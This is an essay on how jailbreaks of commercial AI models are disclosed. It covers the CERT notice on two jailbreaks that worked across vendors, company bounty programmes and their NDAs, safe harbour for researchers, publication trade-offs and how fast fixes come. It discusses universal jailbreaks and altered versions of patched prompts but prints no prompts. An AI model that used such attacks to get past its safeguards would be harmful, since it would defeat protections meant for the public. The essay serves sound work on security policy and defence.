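The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies. In April 2025 it did the same for two jailbreaks, one of which worked on the services of eight companies. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes both in general terms, without the prompts, and lists when the center told the companies.

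| Date of notification | Companies | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 50 |
| 18 March | Meta | 38 |
| 8 April | X | 17 |

The notice lists Microsoft as affected but gives no date for it. If every company had needed 40 days to make a fix, Meta would have been two days short and X 23 days short when the notice was published. Waiting until 18 May would have given both enough time, but the five companies that had known since early March would have had to keep quiet for another three weeks.

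The notice is less helpful about how companies responded. It claims that various companies had made statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's design. The table lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown". Customers could expect a notice about a software flaw to show which versions were safe, but this one doesn't show which companies fixed anything or whether the fixes worked.

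The CERT Coordination Center still got the report to seven competitors without relying on any of them to pass it on. The two people who had reported the jailbreaks to it didn't need to persuade each company separately.

### What developers pay for and forbid

Companies that pay for jailbreaks usually want universal ones and usually want them kept secret. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early test, with a reward of up to $15,000, in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

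A public challenge in 2025 had a different result. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. Only one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The two tests give outsiders some idea of how much effort a jailbreak takes, which a report of a single successful jailbreak doesn't. They can't show whether the filters got weaker, partly because the prototype refused so many harmless questions.

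Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers to harmful biology questions. Participants get free access to a test version of the model and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it.

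Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws differently from jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) supports researchers' right to publish such flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing. The policy excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report to a separate email address. This is probably because attackers may be able to alter a patched jailbreak or use it on another company's model. That is a good reason to keep the prompt secret, but not to stop the finder from announcing that the safeguard failed.

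OpenAI has a similar arrangement. OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March but left jailbreaks to private campaigns for selected researchers. In April it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five questions about biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the campaign an ongoing private programme.

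OpenAI pays much more for the worst software flaws than for jailbreaks, up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A severe software flaw could expose customers' data, and criminals may bid more for one, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the company worries less about jailbreaks. Still, it gives skilled researchers who want to make money some reason to look for software flaws instead.

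### What protects researchers

People who test a chatbot's safeguards may be breaking its terms of service, and could lose their accounts or be sued. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who do this testing in good faith. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67 percent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't.

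Whether a safe harbour covers jailbreaks depends on its wording. Anthropic's safe harbour for software researchers protects people who follow a policy that excludes attacks on the company's models, so it probably doesn't protect jailbreakers. Anthropic also has sole discretion to decide whether somebody acted in good faith.

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard promise in January 2026 that companies can make to AI researchers. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and to support them if somebody else makes a legal claim against them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a jailbreak on eight companies' models would need protection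 from all eight.

A company's promise can't bind a public prosecutor, so some researchers want legal protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the group Disclose.io, found that none of ten American state bills on advanced AI includes a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers, so they don't forbid such work. But a bill that lists AI-assisted cyberattacks as a critical risk without distinguishing them from security tests may still deter researchers.

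Developers also worry that competition law might penalise rivals for cooperating too closely. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to stop this from deterring companies from working together on AI security. If it passed, developers would have one less reason not to warn each other about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

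### How much to publish

Some independent jailbreakers publish every jailbreak as soon as it works. Kerckhoffs's principle partly supports them, since a safeguard that fails once people know a trick was already weak. When the prompt is public, anyone can repeat the test, so the company can't easily dismiss the finding or exaggerate how well it has fixed the problem. Some academics want openness for the same reason. Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, requires researchers to release the attacks they submit.

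Publishing a jailbreak lets many people who could never have found it copy it. It can also make tests less reliable. If developers train their models on the published prompts, the models will do better on those prompts without necessarily resisting new ones.

MLCommons's report on the eight open-weight models gives an overall grade for each model, and average results across all the models for each type of harm and each category of attack. MLCommons withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the harm they expected, because a published result cannot be taken back. They considered, for instance, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials.

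That approach can lead to publication as well as secrecy. Maple and colleagues don't expect ever to publish individual models' results on indiscriminate weapons, but child safety experts told them that a breakdown by model would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons plans to publish that breakdown when it can give margins of error.

Outsiders can't repeat the tests, which matters because the automated judges made more errors than MLCommons had aimed for. Readers also can't tell whether the 21-point increase in the smaller models came from one very effective jailbreak or from all of them. Approved auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions, but the only such review Maple and colleagues mention is a member organisation's review of the attack code. A check by somebody unconnected with the project would be more convincing.

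MLCommons used only attacks that were already widely known. A determined attacker could probably find them elsewhere, so withholding them may protect the benchmark more than it prevents misuse.

The most secretive option is to tell only the developer and perhaps the government, as the bounty programmes more or less require. This makes most sense for universal jailbreaks that expose information about biological weapons, since few outsiders could help with the fix and a single misuse could be catastrophic. However, nobody else can then judge the finding. In the Fable 5 case, a company and a government disagreed about whether a jailbreak was serious, and only one outside expert had read the report. Other developers may also leave the same weakness unfixed because nobody has told them about it.

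A shared severity scale could make secret reports more informative, because a company could announce that it had fixed a severe jailbreak without revealing the method. The public would have more reason to trust the rating if someone other than the company assigned it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Anthropic started pushing for a shared scale after Fable 5 had been offline for about three weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has since released the first version of a framework for rating attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari's *Explained*.

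### How quickly and how well companies fix jailbreaks

Researchers can measure how long software companies take to fix a flaw because many reports and patches have public dates. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, includes a sample of 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and gives companies 120 days to fix them. In this sample, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser had a shorter median of 36 to 45 days in 2026.

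Software patches also tend to come out before the public warning. *X.js* (2026), a study of one type of flaw in JavaScript software, found that 70 percent of warnings up to 2018 had no recorded patch, compared with 6 percent in 2026. By then, 90 percent of the patches had come out in the 30 days before the warning, as one would expect if the people who found the flaws were coordinating with the developers.

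No AI company appears to publish comparable figures for jailbreaks. The CERT notice gives dates for the reports but none for the fixes. Anthropic had a filter against the Fable 5 jailbreak in place when the model returned after about three weeks offline. That case was hardly typical, because the company couldn't sell its best public model in the meantime and had a government waiting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through a hypothetical developer that patches jailbreaks every 24 hours. That is well under the limit of 2.4 days in the earlier example of a famous jailbreak, but the 24-hour figure is an assumption.

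There is a little more evidence on whether fixed jailbreaks come back in altered form. In the 2023 tests by Shen and colleagues, altered copies of old prompts often worked on a version of GPT-3.5 that blocked most of the originals. No later study seems to have tracked how many reported jailbreaks returned after a fix. The hypothetical developer in the safety case tests for this by making many variations of each jailbreak it finds and giving them to different testers. A real company could do the same after every patch and publish the share of variations that still worked, without publishing the prompts.

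It is also unclear how much published examples improve defences. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week missed far fewer jailbreaks than one they did not retrain, so fresh examples clearly help. But a company that hosts a model can also collect examples from its own users, and nobody has separated the benefit of public prompts from that of private ones. It also seems that nobody has measured how often two people independently find the same jailbreak, a rate that matters a great deal in the debate over keeping software flaws secret.

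A developer could test the effect of publication with jailbreaks it has already patched. It would exclude any that still work on open-weight models or involve very dangerous information, then publish a randomly chosen half of the rest. It would then check whether people on its service tried altered versions of the published half more often, which would be a harm, and whether other companies' models became more resistant to the published half than to the secret half, which would be a benefit. Current non-disclosure agreements prevent bounty hunters from running this experiment with their own findings without the company's permission.
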